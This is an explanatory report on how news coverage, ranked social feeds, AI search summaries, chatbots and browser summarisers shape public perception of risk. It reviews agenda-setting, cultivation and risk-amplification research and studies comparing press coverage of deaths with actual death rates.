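# How AI Summaries, Chatbots and Ranked Feeds Shape Public Perception of Risk

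## How news, feeds and AI tools can change a reader's sense of danger

Risk perception means how likely and how serious people judge a danger to be. Most people never meet a murderer, a plane crash or an Ebola patient, so they judge such dangers by what they read, watch and hear, much of it news. News organisations give rare, dramatic dangers far more space than common ones. For most of the twentieth century, readers saw more or less what editors had decided to print. Today, services called information intermediaries often select, rank or rewrite what publishers produce before readers see it. Social media feeds use algorithms to order posts, search engines place a generated answer above their links, chatbots answer questions about the news, and some browsers shorten articles on request.

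An intermediary such as a ranked feed or chatbot can make a reader's sense of danger more or less accurate than newspapers alone would. It might give even more prominence to a killing that already led every front page, or it might supply the crime rate that the newspapers left out. Telling these cases apart requires a measure of prominence and a baseline to compare it with.

### Prominence and harm

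Salience is how prominent an issue or danger is in a text, a feed or a person's mind. In a text, researchers can count it in stories, headlines, words or minutes of airtime. Salience distortion is a gap between the prominence a danger gets and a stated measure of its size, such as its share of deaths. The representation ratio turns that gap into a number:

representation ratio = share of coverage ÷ share of harm

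A ratio of 1 means proportionate coverage. If knife killings cause 0.5% of the deaths in a county and take up 10% of the local paper's stories about death, the ratio is 20. If they make up 15% of the paper's stories about death that appear in a feed, the feed's ratio is 30, and it has amplified the distortion. If they make up 5%, the ratio is 10 and the feed has dampened the distortion, although knife killings still get ten times their proportionate space. When the paper gives too little space to a danger such as heart failure, a feed that gives it an even smaller share also amplifies the distortion.

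The ratio depends on the measure of harm. Murder victims tend to be younger than people who die of heart disease, so counting lost years of life instead of deaths would lower the ratio for murder. Good journalism need not produce a ratio of 1, because a killing raises questions about guilt and policing that a heart attack does not. The ratio also doesn't measure emotional force, so two reports of equal length count the same even if one is a court notice and the other describes the wounds.

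### Why prominence matters to judgement

The usual explanation is a mental shortcut that Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, named the availability heuristic. They proposed that people often judge how frequent or probable something is by how easily examples come to mind. This usually works, because common things are generally easier to recall or imagine than rare ones. It misleads when something other than frequency makes examples easy to recall.

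In one of their ten studies, they asked 152 people about five consonants (K, L, N, R and V), which all appear more often as the third letter of an English word than as the first. People can think of words much more easily by their first letter than by their third. 105 of them said the first position was more likely for most of the letters, and the median guess for each letter was that it came first twice as often as third. Paying people for accuracy made no difference in another version of the study.

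*Medicine in the Popular Press*, an article on how media coverage affects perceptions of disease, argues that a shared source such as the media could explain why people misjudge risks in similar ways. People learn about risks from the media and from people they know. Acquaintances differ from person to person, so mistakes learned from them should vary too. Yet people tend to overestimate rare causes of death and underestimate common ones, a pattern that *Perceptions of control over different causes of death* also found in the UK. The argument is suggestive, but it leaves open whether coverage shapes people's fears or whether editors and readers simply find the same deaths gripping. Researchers have worked on that question for decades in studies of agenda-setting (issues prominent in the media become the issues the public thinks important) and cultivation (long exposure moves people's picture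 of the world towards the one the media show).

### A stabbing, from newsroom to reader

Imagine that a man stabs a stranger outside a railway station in a mid-sized town on a Friday night. The victim survives. It is the third such attack in ten years.

The local editor decides whether the attack leads the site, which photograph goes with it and whether the headline reads "Man held after station stabbing" or "Town in fear". The arrest, the charge and the trial will each give the newsroom a new story about the same attack, which amplifies readers' sense of danger. One sentence saying that this is the third attack in ten years would reduce it.

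Search engines and news apps then pass on much of the newsroom's emphasis. Google describes its choice of top stories as "based primarily on what publishers are writing about", and shows the same ones to everyone in a country who has the same language settings. Software that follows publishers in this way doesn't correct imbalances in how much they cover each subject. It can also make those imbalances larger, because a short list has room only for the stories that most outlets are covering.

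A **ranked feed** is a stream of posts ordered by an algorithm, usually by predicted engagement rather than time. Meta's description of its process, *Facebook Feed AI system* (updated June 2026), lists four steps. First, the software gathers posts from the user's friends, pages and groups, leaving out those flagged for breaking the rules. Second, it analyzes signals about each post, such as who wrote it and how the user has responded to that person's earlier posts, and a lightweight model picks out about 500. Third, more models predict what the user will do with each of these, such as scroll past it or follow its link and stay on the other site for a while. Fourth, a relevance score sets the order.

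Twitter, now X, published its version of the scoring formula in 2023. The software estimated the probability of each action, multiplied it by a weight and added up the results, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. With invented weights of 1 for a like and 10 for a reply, a post about the stabbing that 2% of users would like and 3% would reply to scores 0.02 × 1 + 0.03 × 10 = 0.32. A post about a dangerous road junction, with 6% likes and 0.5% replies, scores 0.11 and ranks lower, even if more people have died there. The new feed code X released in January 2026 still uses predicted actions to score posts, though according to the trade site PPC Land it replaces hand-made features with a model's predictions.

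None of the predictions Meta lists estimates how common or deadly a post's subject is. The feed can still dampen a user's sense of danger, because it may rank crime posts lower for someone who always scrolls past them. Facebook also offers a "Show less" button and a chronological view. Meta says it tries to keep a balanced mix of content types, but its example is about formats, such as not showing several videos in a row. That would not prevent a user from seeing five posts about one stabbing if their formats differed.

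An AI search summary is a generated answer on a search results page. Google calls its version AI Overviews and describes two techniques behind it in its guide for website owners. In retrieval-augmented generation, the ordinary ranking systems fetch pages from the search index, and a model uses them to write an answer with links. In query fan-out, the model first generates several related searches. In Google's example, a question about a lawn full of weeds might also trigger a search for the best herbicides.

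If someone asks an AI tool "is the station area safe", it might search for "station stabbing" and "crime rate by town". If it finds six reports of Friday's attack, its answer may read like six warnings. An answer based on police statistics may instead include the number that the news reports left out.

**The chatbot with web search.** According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, the chatbot may search automatically when a question would benefit from current information. It typically rewrites the question into one or more targeted queries for outside search providers, and may send narrower ones after the first results come in. The rewriting can draw on the user's approximate location and on memories saved from earlier conversations, so a user who asks whether it is safe to walk home at night could get an answer about the station stabbing without naming the town. When no search runs,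 the model answers from its training data, which does not include Friday's attack. Unlike a newspaper reader, the user can also ask how often such attacks happen. OpenAI warns that results and citations can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect. For example, a report from before the arrest would describe the attacker as still at large.

A **browser summariser** is a built-in feature that shortens whatever page the user has open. Mozilla's *Under the hood* explains how the company built one for Firefox on the iPhone. When the user shakes the phone, the software sends the page's text to a language model, which returns a short summary. The feature consults no other source, so an error on the page can reappear in the summary, as Mozilla's *Use Firefox to summarize webpages* cautions.

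To choose a model, Mozilla had another model, GPT-4o, grade test summaries for coherence, consistency with the source, relevance and fluency. Those criteria should catch an invented second victim, but they don't include tone or the size of a risk. In a second invented story, a study finds that eating smoked fish every day raises the risk of a certain cancer by 20%, from 10 people in 1,000 to 12. A summary that keeps only the 20% would be coherent, fluent and consistent with the article, but much more alarming. One that keeps "from 10 to 12 in 1,000" and drops the 20% would be calmer than the article.

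*Action, Ease & Personalization* (Barchas-Lichtenstein, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with 53 regular chatbot users in the US and India. Interviewees tended to take linked sources as a sign that an answer was accurate, and rarely felt the need to open them. They checked when the stakes were high or when the answer contradicted what they had assumed. If other users behave the same way, they will often not check an answer that confirms an existing fear. But the sample is small, and the researchers decline to generalise from it about how common any behaviour is.

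### Selection, transformation and effect

This process has three parts. Selection determines which stories, issues and sources a person sees. Transformation is the rewriting of a story before the person reads it. The effect is any resulting change in the person's beliefs, feelings or behaviour. A ranked feed mostly selects, while a browser summariser only transforms, because the user has already picked the page. AI search summaries and chatbots select and transform.

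Researchers usually study the choice of topics, the tone and the amount people read separately, and a result about one doesn't settle the others. For example, an audit (a systematic outside test of a deployed service) might find that a chatbot cites crime reports far more often than road safety reports, but the chatbot may still write about crime in a flat, factual tone. A comparison of texts might find that AI summaries are less frightening than the articles they summarize, but readers who get through five summaries in the time one article used to take could still end up thinking about crime more.

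The content of a text doesn't show what its readers believe. A reader may skip the frightening paragraph, distrust the source or already know about the danger. Surveys can measure people's fear, but they have difficulty showing what caused it. If heavy users of a feed are more afraid of crime than light users, the feed may have frightened them, or frightened people may go looking for crime news. An experiment that randomly assigns people to different versions of a text can separate those two explanations, but it doesn't show which version people would have seen outside the experiment or whether the fear lasts until the following week.

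### How many people get news this way

The best usage figures come from the Digital News Report 2026, a survey of about 97,500 people in 48 markets by the Reuters Institute at Oxford University. Its chapter on chatbots, *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), reports that 10% of people use standalone chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier. The share is 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest. Only 1% of people call AI their main source of news. Among those who use chatbots for news, 42% ask follow-up questions, 35% get the latest news and 34% have news summarised, so chatbots both select and transform the news these people see.

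Trust in news from chatbots is 20% across the whole population, compared with 37% for news in general. Trust in chatbot news is 44% among chatbot users and 17% among non-users. Experience may build trust, but the Reuters Institute also points out that people still have to choose to use a chatbot for news, and those who distrust the technology are less likely to do so.

The Reuters Institute classes 38% of these users as "news lovers", compared with 22% of all respondents. They also draw on many other outlets, which makes it hard to isolate the chatbot's effect on their sense of danger. Some 42% say they always or often click through to the original source, which seems inconsistent with what Barchas-Lichtenstein and colleagues heard in their interviews. People may well overstate how often they check.

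AI Overviews reach people who never chose to use AI for news. Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* says that users cannot turn the feature off, although they can filter results to show only web links. Exposure therefore depends heavily on when Google's systems produce a summary. Google's May 2024 post *AI Overviews* said the company aimed not to show them for hard news topics. Search Engine Roundtable's *AI Overviews Showing For Breaking News More Often And Above Top Stories* notes that a Google vice president repeated in May 2025 that hard news searches purposefully do not trigger them.

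Google has been less strict in practice. The ADM+S Centre's *Google AI search summaries vary across political and news searches, study finds* (2026) describes an Australian audit of more than 17,000 search results from April to June 2025, in which nearly half of the political and news searches produced an AI Overview. Many of those searches concerned long-running political issues, so the figure does not show that Google broke its rule half the time. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Show Less Often For Breaking News* (2026) reports figures from the analytics firm Newzdash showing that AI Overviews appeared for about 61% of health searches, 14% of national news searches and 5% of searches for breaking news and major headlines. A reader looking up smoked fish and cancer would probably have seen a summary, while one looking up the stabbing on Friday night would probably have seen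 only links. In June the Reuters Institute likewise found that the summaries were restricted in the UK for searches about the latest news but available for those seeking more context, so the second reader might have got one on Monday by asking whether the town was dangerous.

That boundary has since moved, as Tobitt (2026) reported at the end of July in *Google adds Top Stories links to many news-related AI summaries*. Google was increasingly using AI Overviews to summarise breaking news, and since June it had also been placing its Top Stories box of publishers' links inside some of the summaries in the UK and the US. In the UK, 17.5% of the Top Stories boxes that Newzdash tracked now appeared inside AI Overviews.

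## Agenda-setting and cultivation research since the 1970s

None of these services existed when researchers first tried to show that news changes what people worry about. In the late 1960s Americans read a local paper and chose between three television networks, so most people in a town saw roughly the same coverage. That made it easy to compare the news with public opinion, but it left almost nobody who had missed the news to serve as a comparison group. Researchers have designed much of the later work to get round this problem.

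### The Chapel Hill study

During the 1968 presidential campaign, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw asked 100 undecided registered voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which two or three things the government should concentrate on, whatever the politicians were saying. They also measured the space, airtime and prominence that nine news outlets gave each issue. *Agenda-Setting Theory* (Weiss, 2009) lists these outlets as four local newspapers, The New York Times, Time, Newsweek and the evening news on NBC and CBS. Their 1972 article reported a correlation of 0.97 between the emphasis that major news items gave each issue and the voters' priorities. One of the five main issues was law and order, so agenda-setting research has dealt with danger from the start.

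Many later studies use a rank correlation, which compares two orderings of the same list:

rank correlation = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ n(n² − 1)

Here n is the number of issues and d is the difference between an issue's rank in the news and its rank on the public's list. If two lists of five issues differ only in the order of two adjacent issues, the result is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Of the 120 possible orders, 5 match at least that well, so chance alone would produce such a match about 4% of the time. A very high figure from a list this short is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, and the replications matter more than the original figure.

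McCombs, in *The Agenda-Setting Role of the Mass Media*, counts more than 300 published studies of agenda-setting and reports that the vast majority of correlations between media coverage and public concern are 0.5 or higher. The correlations vary widely from place to place. In Pamplona in 1995, residents' concerns correlated at 0.90 with coverage in the main local newspaper, while in a mayoral election in Machida, near Tokyo, the correlation was 0.39.

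McCombs and Shaw took their result to mean that voters learned from the media which issues were important. The same correlation would appear if editors were following their audience. As Weiss notes, news organisations have ratings and market research that show what people want to read about. The correlation would also appear if events drove both news coverage and voters' concerns. A war or an earthquake can top the news and the public's worries even if neither influenced the other.

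The study also compared totals, so it can't show whether the voters who read most about law and order were the ones who worried about it. Asking each person how much news they consume doesn't fully solve this. Bartels (1993) warns in *Messages Received* that people's reports of their own exposure may be biased in ways that create artificial correlations with their opinions, especially when the question mentions a specific issue. For example, someone who is afraid of crime may remember more crime stories without having read more of them.

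Following the two lists over time helps a little in working out which influences the other. Before the 1997 elections in Buenos Aires, the correlation between the list from five newspapers and the public's list rose from 0.43 in September to 0.80 in October. McCombs reads this as voters learning from the news, but editors could also have learned more during that month about what voters cared about.

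### Experiments that changed the news

Researchers can settle the direction of causation by altering the news and seeing whether opinion follows. Iyengar, Peters and Kinder (1982), in *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs*, paid residents of New Haven, Connecticut, $20 each to come to an office at Yale on six consecutive days. Participants filled in a questionnaire on the first day and answered the questions again on the last. On the four days between, they watched what they believed was the previous evening's network news, but the researchers had edited the tapes. Thirteen people saw four stories about weaknesses in American defence, totalling 18 minutes, and fifteen others saw no defence stories.

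The group that saw the stories ranked defence sixth out of eight national problems beforehand and second, behind inflation, afterwards. Its place in the other group's ranking barely moved. The change in scores was smaller than the jump in rank suggests. Each problem had an importance score between 4 and 20, and after adjustment for initial scores, the two groups differed by about 1.7 points on defence, roughly a tenth of the scale. A shift of that size could move defence past four other problems only if their scores were close together.

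In a second experiment, 15 minutes of stories about pollution moved it from fifth place to second. Eight stories about inflation had no effect, probably because participants already rated it 18.5 out of 20, which left little room for it to rise. A study of crime news could find no effect for the same reason if its participants already rank crime near the top.

These experiments were small. The researchers randomly assigned whole sessions of five to ten viewers rather than individuals, so there were fewer independent units than viewers. Participants completed the final questionnaire only a day after the last broadcast. In the first experiment, the control group saw no coverage of defence, a bigger contrast than most viewers would find between channels. Iyengar and Kinder later ran more experiments, which they combined with opinion surveys in their book *News That Matters*.

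The 1982 paper also reports that people who remembered more of the stories did not change their minds more. This counts against any theory that coverage works by giving people more facts to remember. It is compatible with the availability heuristic, which depends on how easily people remember things, not how much they remember. Viewers who mentally argued with the stories changed their minds less, and most of these viewers knew a lot about politics.

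Iyengar and colleagues found that coverage could also change the basis on which people judged a leader, an effect they called priming. In the second experiment, the correlation between ratings of President Carter's record on defence and ratings of his overall performance was 0.88 among viewers who saw the defence stories and 0.53 among the rest.

Nobody ran a randomised experiment of this kind with working news outlets on a national scale for another 35 years. For *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, King, Schneer and White (2017) spent nearly five years building relationships with 48 mostly small American outlets. For each trial, two to five of these outlets agreed to write about a subject within one of 11 policy areas, such as immigration, climate or water. The researchers then picked two consecutive weeks in which they expected similar news and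 randomly chose which week the articles would run.

Across 35 trials, the articles led Americans to write about 13,000 extra Twitter posts per trial in the policy area concerned. This was a 10.4% increase over the whole week's volume, which is a lot for about three small outlets. The headline figure of 62.7% compares several days of extra posts with the volume of one ordinary day. The increase was largest on the first day and had disappeared by the sixth. The balance of opinion in the posts also moved 2.3 percentage points toward the articles' position. Democrats and Republicans responded about equally, as did men and women.

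This is strong evidence that news causes discussion. It is weaker evidence about how news affects people's sense of danger, because the outlets had to be able to hold the articles until the chosen week, which ruled out breaking news such as the station stabbing. People can also post about a subject without being afraid of it.

Anand, King and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets*, measured fear. Working with Focus Online, a large German news site, they showed 3,251 volunteers a copy of its home page. Some saw a true news item reporting that crime had fallen for the fifth year in a row, while others saw an invented version in which it had risen. Of those who saw the true item, 68.5% correctly answered that crime had fallen, compared with 35.2% of those who saw the false one. But the two groups felt equally safe walking alone in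 their neighbourhood after dark.

A 33-point gap in what people believe about crime, with no gap in how safe they feel, is a good reason to treat the two separately. It doesn't show that news never frightens people, because the volunteers saw only one short item about national statistics and answered questions straight away. A month of reports about attacks at their own station might make them feel less safe.

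McCombs explains why some people are easier to influence than others by their "need for orientation", which is high when a topic seems relevant to them and they are uncertain about it. In one election study, newspapers' emphasis on issues correlated with readers' priorities at 0.29 among people with a low need for orientation and 0.68 among those with a high one. For television, the correlations were 0.05 and 0.55. Coverage that people consider irrelevant can fail completely to influence them. The American press covered President Clinton's affair with Monica Lewinsky for months, but most of the public still declined to judge his presidency by it.

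### Which features of a danger stand out

News also affects which aspects of an issue people think about, an effect researchers call second-level agenda-setting. The first level concerns objects, such as crime or pollution, and the second concerns their attributes. For example, crime reports can focus on strangers or acquaintances, and on the victim's injuries or the long-term trend.

The attributes of an issue that news coverage emphasizes can affect how important the whole issue seems. Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004), in *Agenda-Setting Research*, describe work by Salma Ghanem on Texas between 1992 and 1994, when the share of Texans who named crime as the country's most important problem rose from 2% to more than a third, although the crime rate was falling. The amount of crime coverage in Texas newspapers correlated with public concern at 0.70. Stories that presented crime as a threat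 to ordinary people, such as robberies in broad daylight and random shootings, correlated with it slightly more strongly, at 0.78. Gang fights in distant cities did not especially worry Texans.

The Texas case answers one objection to the Chapel Hill study, because a real rise in crime can't explain both the coverage and the concern. It doesn't rule out the possibility that editors were responding to public worry. The difference between 0.70 and 0.78 is also small, given that the two series overlap and cover only two and a half years.

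The tone of coverage can work against the effect of its volume. Before Germany's 1990 election, the tabloid Bild increased its coverage of the problems of the former East Germany, but exposure to the paper was associated with less concern about them. Weaver and colleagues report that Schoenbach and Semetko, who studied the campaign, attributed this to the optimistic predictions that filled almost all of the early stories. A method that counts stories, as the representation ratio does, would have wrongly predicted greater concern among Bild's readers.

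### Cultivation theory

Agenda-setting researchers look for changes over days or weeks, but George Gerbner, who led a long research project at the University of Pennsylvania, was interested in changes over years. He thought that people who spent years watching the same kinds of television stories would come to see the real world as television portrayed it, whichever programmes they chose.

The first half of George Gerbner's method was to measure what television drama contained. Every year from 1967, his team recorded a sample of network programmes and counted the acts of physical violence and the characters involved. By *Violence Profile No. 11* (Gerbner, Gross and colleagues, 1980), the sample had reached 1,674 programmes. Over 11 years, about 60% of the main male characters in prime time and 40% of the main female characters committed or suffered violence. According to the Museum of Broadcast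 Communications' *Audience Research*, crime was at least ten times as common in prime time as in reality.

In the second half, Gerbner's team surveyed people about the world without mentioning television, then compared the answers of heavy and light viewers. Suppose 50% of heavy viewers and 42% of light viewers said that most people would take advantage of you if they could, which was one of Gerbner's survey questions. The cultivation differential would be 8 percentage points. Heavy viewers tended to be more mistrustful and to think violence was more common, an outlook Gerbner called the mean world syndrome.

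Gerbner did not think experiments could test his theory, because there was no comparable group who had grown up without television, and a few days in a laboratory was little like years of watching at home. Gerbner and colleagues even argued that stable opinions could be an effect of television, since programmes repeat the same lessons and might stop people from changing their minds. This argument makes the theory very hard to test, though it is a reasonable view of a medium everyone uses.

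The psychologist L. J. Shrum later supplied a mechanism based on the availability heuristic. Someone who watches a lot of crime drama has many recent and vivid examples of crime in memory, and when asked how common violent crime is, draws on them without checking whether they came from fiction. Consistent with this, Shrum found that heavy viewers gave higher estimates and answered faster. When he and his colleagues made people think about television before answering, the difference between heavy and light viewers disappeared, presumably because people then discounted the fictional examples. The mechanism explains estimates of how common something is better than it explains a general mistrust of strangers, which people probably form over time rather than when asked.

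### Doob, Hirsch and Gerbner's replies

The method's obvious weakness is that heavy and light viewers differ in other ways. In 1979 Anthony Doob and Glenn Macdonald tested one of these differences, the crime rate where people lived. They went door to door in high- and low-crime areas of Toronto and its suburbs, asking people what they watched and how likely they thought they were to become victims. When they took the local crime rate into account, the overall relationship between viewing and fear disappeared. People in high-crime areas watched more television and also had good reason to be afraid.

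Gerbner replied that the pattern differed between areas. In the high-crime part of the city, people who watched more television were still more afraid. Gerbner and colleagues called this resonance, meaning that television has a stronger effect when a person's surroundings match what they see on screen.

In 1980 and 1981, Paul Hirsch reanalysed the national surveys that Gerbner had used. He found that people who never watched television were often more fearful than light viewers, and that the very heaviest viewers were often less fearful than ordinary heavy viewers. Both findings are hard to reconcile with a theory in which fear rises with viewing. When he controlled for several characteristics at once, such as age, sex, race and education, little of the relationship between viewing and fear remained.

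Gerbner's team answered that non-viewers and extreme viewers were small and unusual groups. They also argued that a correlation near zero can result from opposite effects that cancel out, a pattern they called mainstreaming. In their data, heavier viewing went with more mistrust among white respondents and less among non-white respondents. Suppose 40% of light viewers and 46% of heavy viewers are mistrustful in one group, while in another group of equal size the figures are 70% and 64%. Overall, 55% of both light and heavy viewers are mistrustful, even though the two differ by 6 points within each group.

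Hirsch objected that a theory with both resonance and mainstreaming could explain almost any result. Researchers could count more fear among a subgroup's heavy viewers as cultivation and less fear as mainstreaming. He had a point, because Gerbner's team had introduced both ideas to account for results they already had. The ideas are testable if a researcher states beforehand which groups' views should shift and in which direction.

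The crime-rate objection has since weakened somewhat, at least for news. Romer, Jamieson and Aday (2003), in *Television News and the Cultivation of Fear of Crime*, analysed two sets of national surveys and a survey of more than 2,300 Philadelphia residents. People who watched local television news were more afraid of crime and more concerned about it, regardless of the crime rate where they lived. The study does not rule out that frightened people watch more, either to learn how to protect themselves or because they stay in at night. Gerbner's best evidence that viewing comes before fear came from 349 schoolchildren in New Jersey, among whom heavy viewers became more apprehensive over the following year.

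### How large the effects are

Two meta-analyses of agenda-setting found similar average correlations. Wayne Wanta and Salma Ghanem reported 0.53 across 90 studies in 2007, and Yunjuan Luo and colleagues reported 0.49 across 67 studies in 2019.

For cultivation, Morgan and Shanahan found an average correlation of 0.09 in *Two Decades of Cultivation Research*. Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan (2021) pooled 3,842 results from 406 samples in *Television, Continuity, and Change* and got 0.107. The figure has stayed much the same over five decades, despite cable, video recorders and streaming. Michael Morgan was one of Gerbner's co-authors in 1980, so he is not a neutral party, but the low figure does not make the theory look strong. Pooling also does not establish that viewing affects beliefs, because if the individual results come from comparisons of heavy and light viewers, their average has the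 same weakness as those comparisons.

Agenda-setting and cultivation correlations compare different things, so a fivefold difference in their size does not mean that agenda-setting is five times as strong. Most agenda-setting correlations compare two lists of issues, after averaging over hundreds of people has removed the differences between individuals. Cultivation correlations compare individuals, whose fears also depend on their age, neighborhood, temperament and whether they have ever been robbed, so no single influence is likely to correlate strongly with those fears.

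A correlation of 0.1 means that viewing accounts for 1% of the variation in fear between people (0.1² = 0.01), so you could not reliably guess from someone's viewing habits whether they were afraid. If viewing and fear both follow a bell curve, about 53.2% of the half of adults who watch more will be more fearful than the typical adult, compared with 46.8% of the half who watch less. In a country of 50 million adults, with 25 million in each half, that is 13.3 million people compared with 11.7 million, a difference of 1.6 million.

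A small rise in average fear can produce a proportionally larger rise in the number of very fearful people. If the relationship is causal, a one-standard-deviation increase in everybody's viewing, which is a large change, would raise average fear by a tenth of a standard deviation. The share of adults above a level of fear that 5% used to exceed would then be 6.1%, or about 560,000 more people. If people stop going out after dark at that level, a correlation of 0.1 matters for public policy. If the relationship is not causal, the increase in viewing would not add anyone to this group.

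The Museum of Broadcast Communications argues that 0.1 is an underestimate, because even light viewers have seen a great deal of television and comparing them with heavy viewers leaves out any effect the two groups share. This may be true, but the surveys cannot show it because they don't measure that shared effect.

### The social amplification of risk

Agenda-setting and cultivation researchers mostly study one step, from the media to the audience. In 1988 Roger Kasperson and seven colleagues tried to describe the whole process with their social amplification of risk framework. They wanted to explain why some hazards that experts consider minor cause great public concern and large economic losses, while more serious ones attract little attention.

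Kasperson and his colleagues borrowed their terms from communications engineering. An event produces signals, and "stations" receive them and pass them on stronger or weaker. A station can be a scientist, a newspaper, a government agency, a campaign group or a family. Each one filters the information, interprets it, attaches values to it and discusses it with others before acting. The researchers expected a signal to grow when there was a lot of information, experts disagreed, the presentation was dramatic or the event had a wider symbolic meaning.

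The responses then have further consequences, which the framework compares to ripples. After the station stabbing, the local paper runs five stories and a residents' group shares them. Commuters start driving instead, the station café loses its evening trade, and the council pays for patrols. The paper reports on the café and the patrols, and both reports reach the residents' group. By then, most of what people hear about is the reaction to the stabbing.

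Kasperson and his colleagues called any strengthening of a signal amplification and any weakening attenuation, whether or not the change made the picture more accurate. In their terms, a feed that neglects heart failure even more than the newspapers do attenuates the signal, even though it increases the distortion.

In the same year, Steve Rayner objected that the metaphor implies a true signal that society distorts, when experts' estimates also depend on judgements about what to count. Arie Rip worried that researchers would use the framework mainly to study fears they considered exaggerated. The framework's developers have replied that they do not assume a single true risk and that attenuation matters to them as much as amplification. Both concerns are still good reasons to state the baseline when claiming that a danger has had too much attention.

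A harder problem is that the framework rarely predicts anything. It lists stations and processes, and after an event an analyst can nearly always find some that fit. Ortwin Renn and colleagues did apply it in 1992 to data on 128 hazard events, and found that public reactions depended more on how many people had been exposed to a hazard than on how much harm it had done. But its developers describe it as a way to organise research rather than as a theory.

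### When the station is an algorithm

Agenda-setting theory was built around lists of issues that a whole community shared. An intermediary that shows everyone in a country the same top stories should preserve a shared list, and might even narrow it, while a personalised feed should give people different lists. If half of a country's users see crime at the top of their feeds and half see climate change, each person may adopt their own feed's priorities exactly, yet the results of a national survey would not closely match any one ranking of the news. If a study like the Chapel Hill one found only a weak correlation between news coverage and public priorities, that would therefore not show that feeds had lost their influence. To test for that influence, researchers need to know what each person saw, or to assign feeds at random, as experimenters have done on X.

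King and colleagues found that their articles affected every group about equally, and concluded that America still had one national conversation. Their trials ended in March 2016, just as Twitter began ranking its main timeline by default, so the result may not hold for later feeds.

Chatbot users often choose the topic themselves, which leaves less room for first-level effects unless they ask an open question, such as what is happening in the world. There is more room for the answers to affect which attributes of the topic seem important. Someone who asks whether the station is safe already finds the subject relevant and is uncertain about it, and McCombs expects news to have the most influence under those conditions. That person may also know too little to argue back, like the New Haven viewers whose opinions changed most.

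Cultivation theory gives different predictions for feeds and chatbots. Gerbner assumed that everyone absorbed the same messages whatever they chose to watch, and a personalised feed breaks that assumption. A feed could still produce resonance without mainstreaming by showing one user years of posts in the same frightened tone, particularly if they live in a dangerous area and tend to stop and read about crime. Total hours of use are a poor measure of this exposure, because two people who each scroll for three hours a day may see entirely different posts. Despite this problem, Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan published a meta-analysis of cultivation and social media in 2023.

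A widely used chatbot looks more like the old television networks, because millions of people ask it different questions and get answers in much the same tone. If that tone is consistently calm, cultivation theory implies that heavy users should drift towards a calmer view of the world, and that anxious and complacent users should become more alike. If the tone is cautious, with a warning attached to every answer, calm users should become more worried.

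In Kasperson's terms, a ranked feed mainly changes the volume of a signal, while a summary can also change its drama and remove signs that experts disagree. When alarmed users reply to a post about a stabbing, the feed uses their replies in its next round of ranking, so their reaction strengthens the signal within minutes, without an editor deciding to run a second story. This feedback would count as a ripple in the 1988 framework.

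The theories also differ in how long the effects should take. In New Haven, four evenings of news were enough to change people's priorities, and the number of posts that King and colleagues counted returned to normal within a week. Gerbner expected cultivation to take years. An experiment that changes people's feeds for two weeks could therefore detect agenda-setting but miss cultivation.

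## News coverage of deaths compared with actual deaths

Feeds and AI tools work from articles publishers have already written, so they inherit any imbalance in those articles. Researchers have mostly measured that imbalance using deaths, because governments record a cause for nearly every death and anyone can compare the totals with article counts.

### Guesses about 41 causes of death

Much of this research goes back to *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* by Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978). The researchers chose 41 causes of death, from smallpox, which no longer killed anyone in the United States, to heart disease, which killed about 738,000 Americans a year. In the first experiment, 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic group, looked at 106 pairs of causes and guessed which cause in each pair killed more Americans, and how many times more.

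People could usually tell which of two causes of death was more common when it killed at least twice as many people as the other, but they made some large errors. Asthma killed 20 times as many people as tornadoes, yet most students chose tornadoes. Strokes killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, but only 20% of the students chose strokes, and the average answer was that accidents killed 25 times as many people as strokes.

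In a later experiment, 74 students estimated the yearly deaths from each cause, with one true figure as a guide. They guessed too high for very rare causes and too low for common ones. They also gave some causes much higher estimates than others that were about equally common. By this comparison, their estimates were high for homicide, floods, tornadoes and car accidents, and low for diabetes, asthma, stroke and heart disease.

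Lichtenstein and colleagues found that people overestimate dramatic causes of death relative to other causes. The study is often cited, and it is easy to misread as showing that people overestimate the number of these deaths. In one of the two groups, the average guess for homicide was about 8,400 deaths a year, less than half the true figure of about 18,900. The study counted homicide as overestimated because 8,400 was 2.1 times what the group's other answers would predict for a cause that common. The students thought homicide was nearly as common as stroke, which killed 11 times as many people.

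### Did the newspapers cause the errors?

Lichtenstein and colleagues went through 184 days of the local paper, the Eugene Register-Guard, from 1975. It reported no deaths from 19 of the 41 causes of death they studied, including diabetes and breast cancer. It reported 278 deaths from homicide and 111 from all diseases together. Since disease killed about 92 times as many Americans as homicide did, a homicide death was roughly 230 times as likely to appear in the paper as a death from disease.

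Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic, two of the five authors, extended the count to another newspaper in a 1979 companion article. In a passage reproduced in Seenthis' *Charting Death*, they reported that homicides got about three times as many articles as all diseases, and that those articles tended to be more than twice as long.

The number of deaths the Register-Guard reported from each cause had a correlation of only 0.33 with the true number. The reported number had a correlation with the second kind of error of 0.59 in one group of students and 0.56 in the other, higher than any other single measure the researchers tried. This fits the idea that people's mistakes come from the news, but the correlation is across causes of death, and nobody checked whether students who read the paper made larger errors than students who didn't. Tornadoes may be memorable, which would explain both the editors'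 choices and the students' guesses. The researchers also pointed out that students are young, so they would know few people who had died of a stroke.

The researchers then warned 30 students that publicity and vivid memories could mislead them, and asked them to resist this influence. These students did no better than 22 who had no warning. This result doesn't settle the cause either, because people who know they are biased may still not know by how much.

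Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, searched for studies that had repeated the original American work on both media coverage and people's estimates of deaths. He found only two, one German and one Swiss, and had co-written both. He sorted the causes of death into 22 dramatic and 17 undramatic ones, then compared each cause's rank in the media and in people's estimates with its true rank. The media ranked dramatic causes too high in all three countries, but people's estimates did so only in the original American data. The combined data were about seven times as likely if drama made no difference to people's errors as if it did. The number of deaths from each cause among people's own acquaintances predicted their estimates much better than media coverage did.

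This weakens the argument in *Medicine in the Popular Press* that people's shared mistakes point to a shared source such as the media. Students of the same age may make similar mistakes because the people they know tend to die of similar things.

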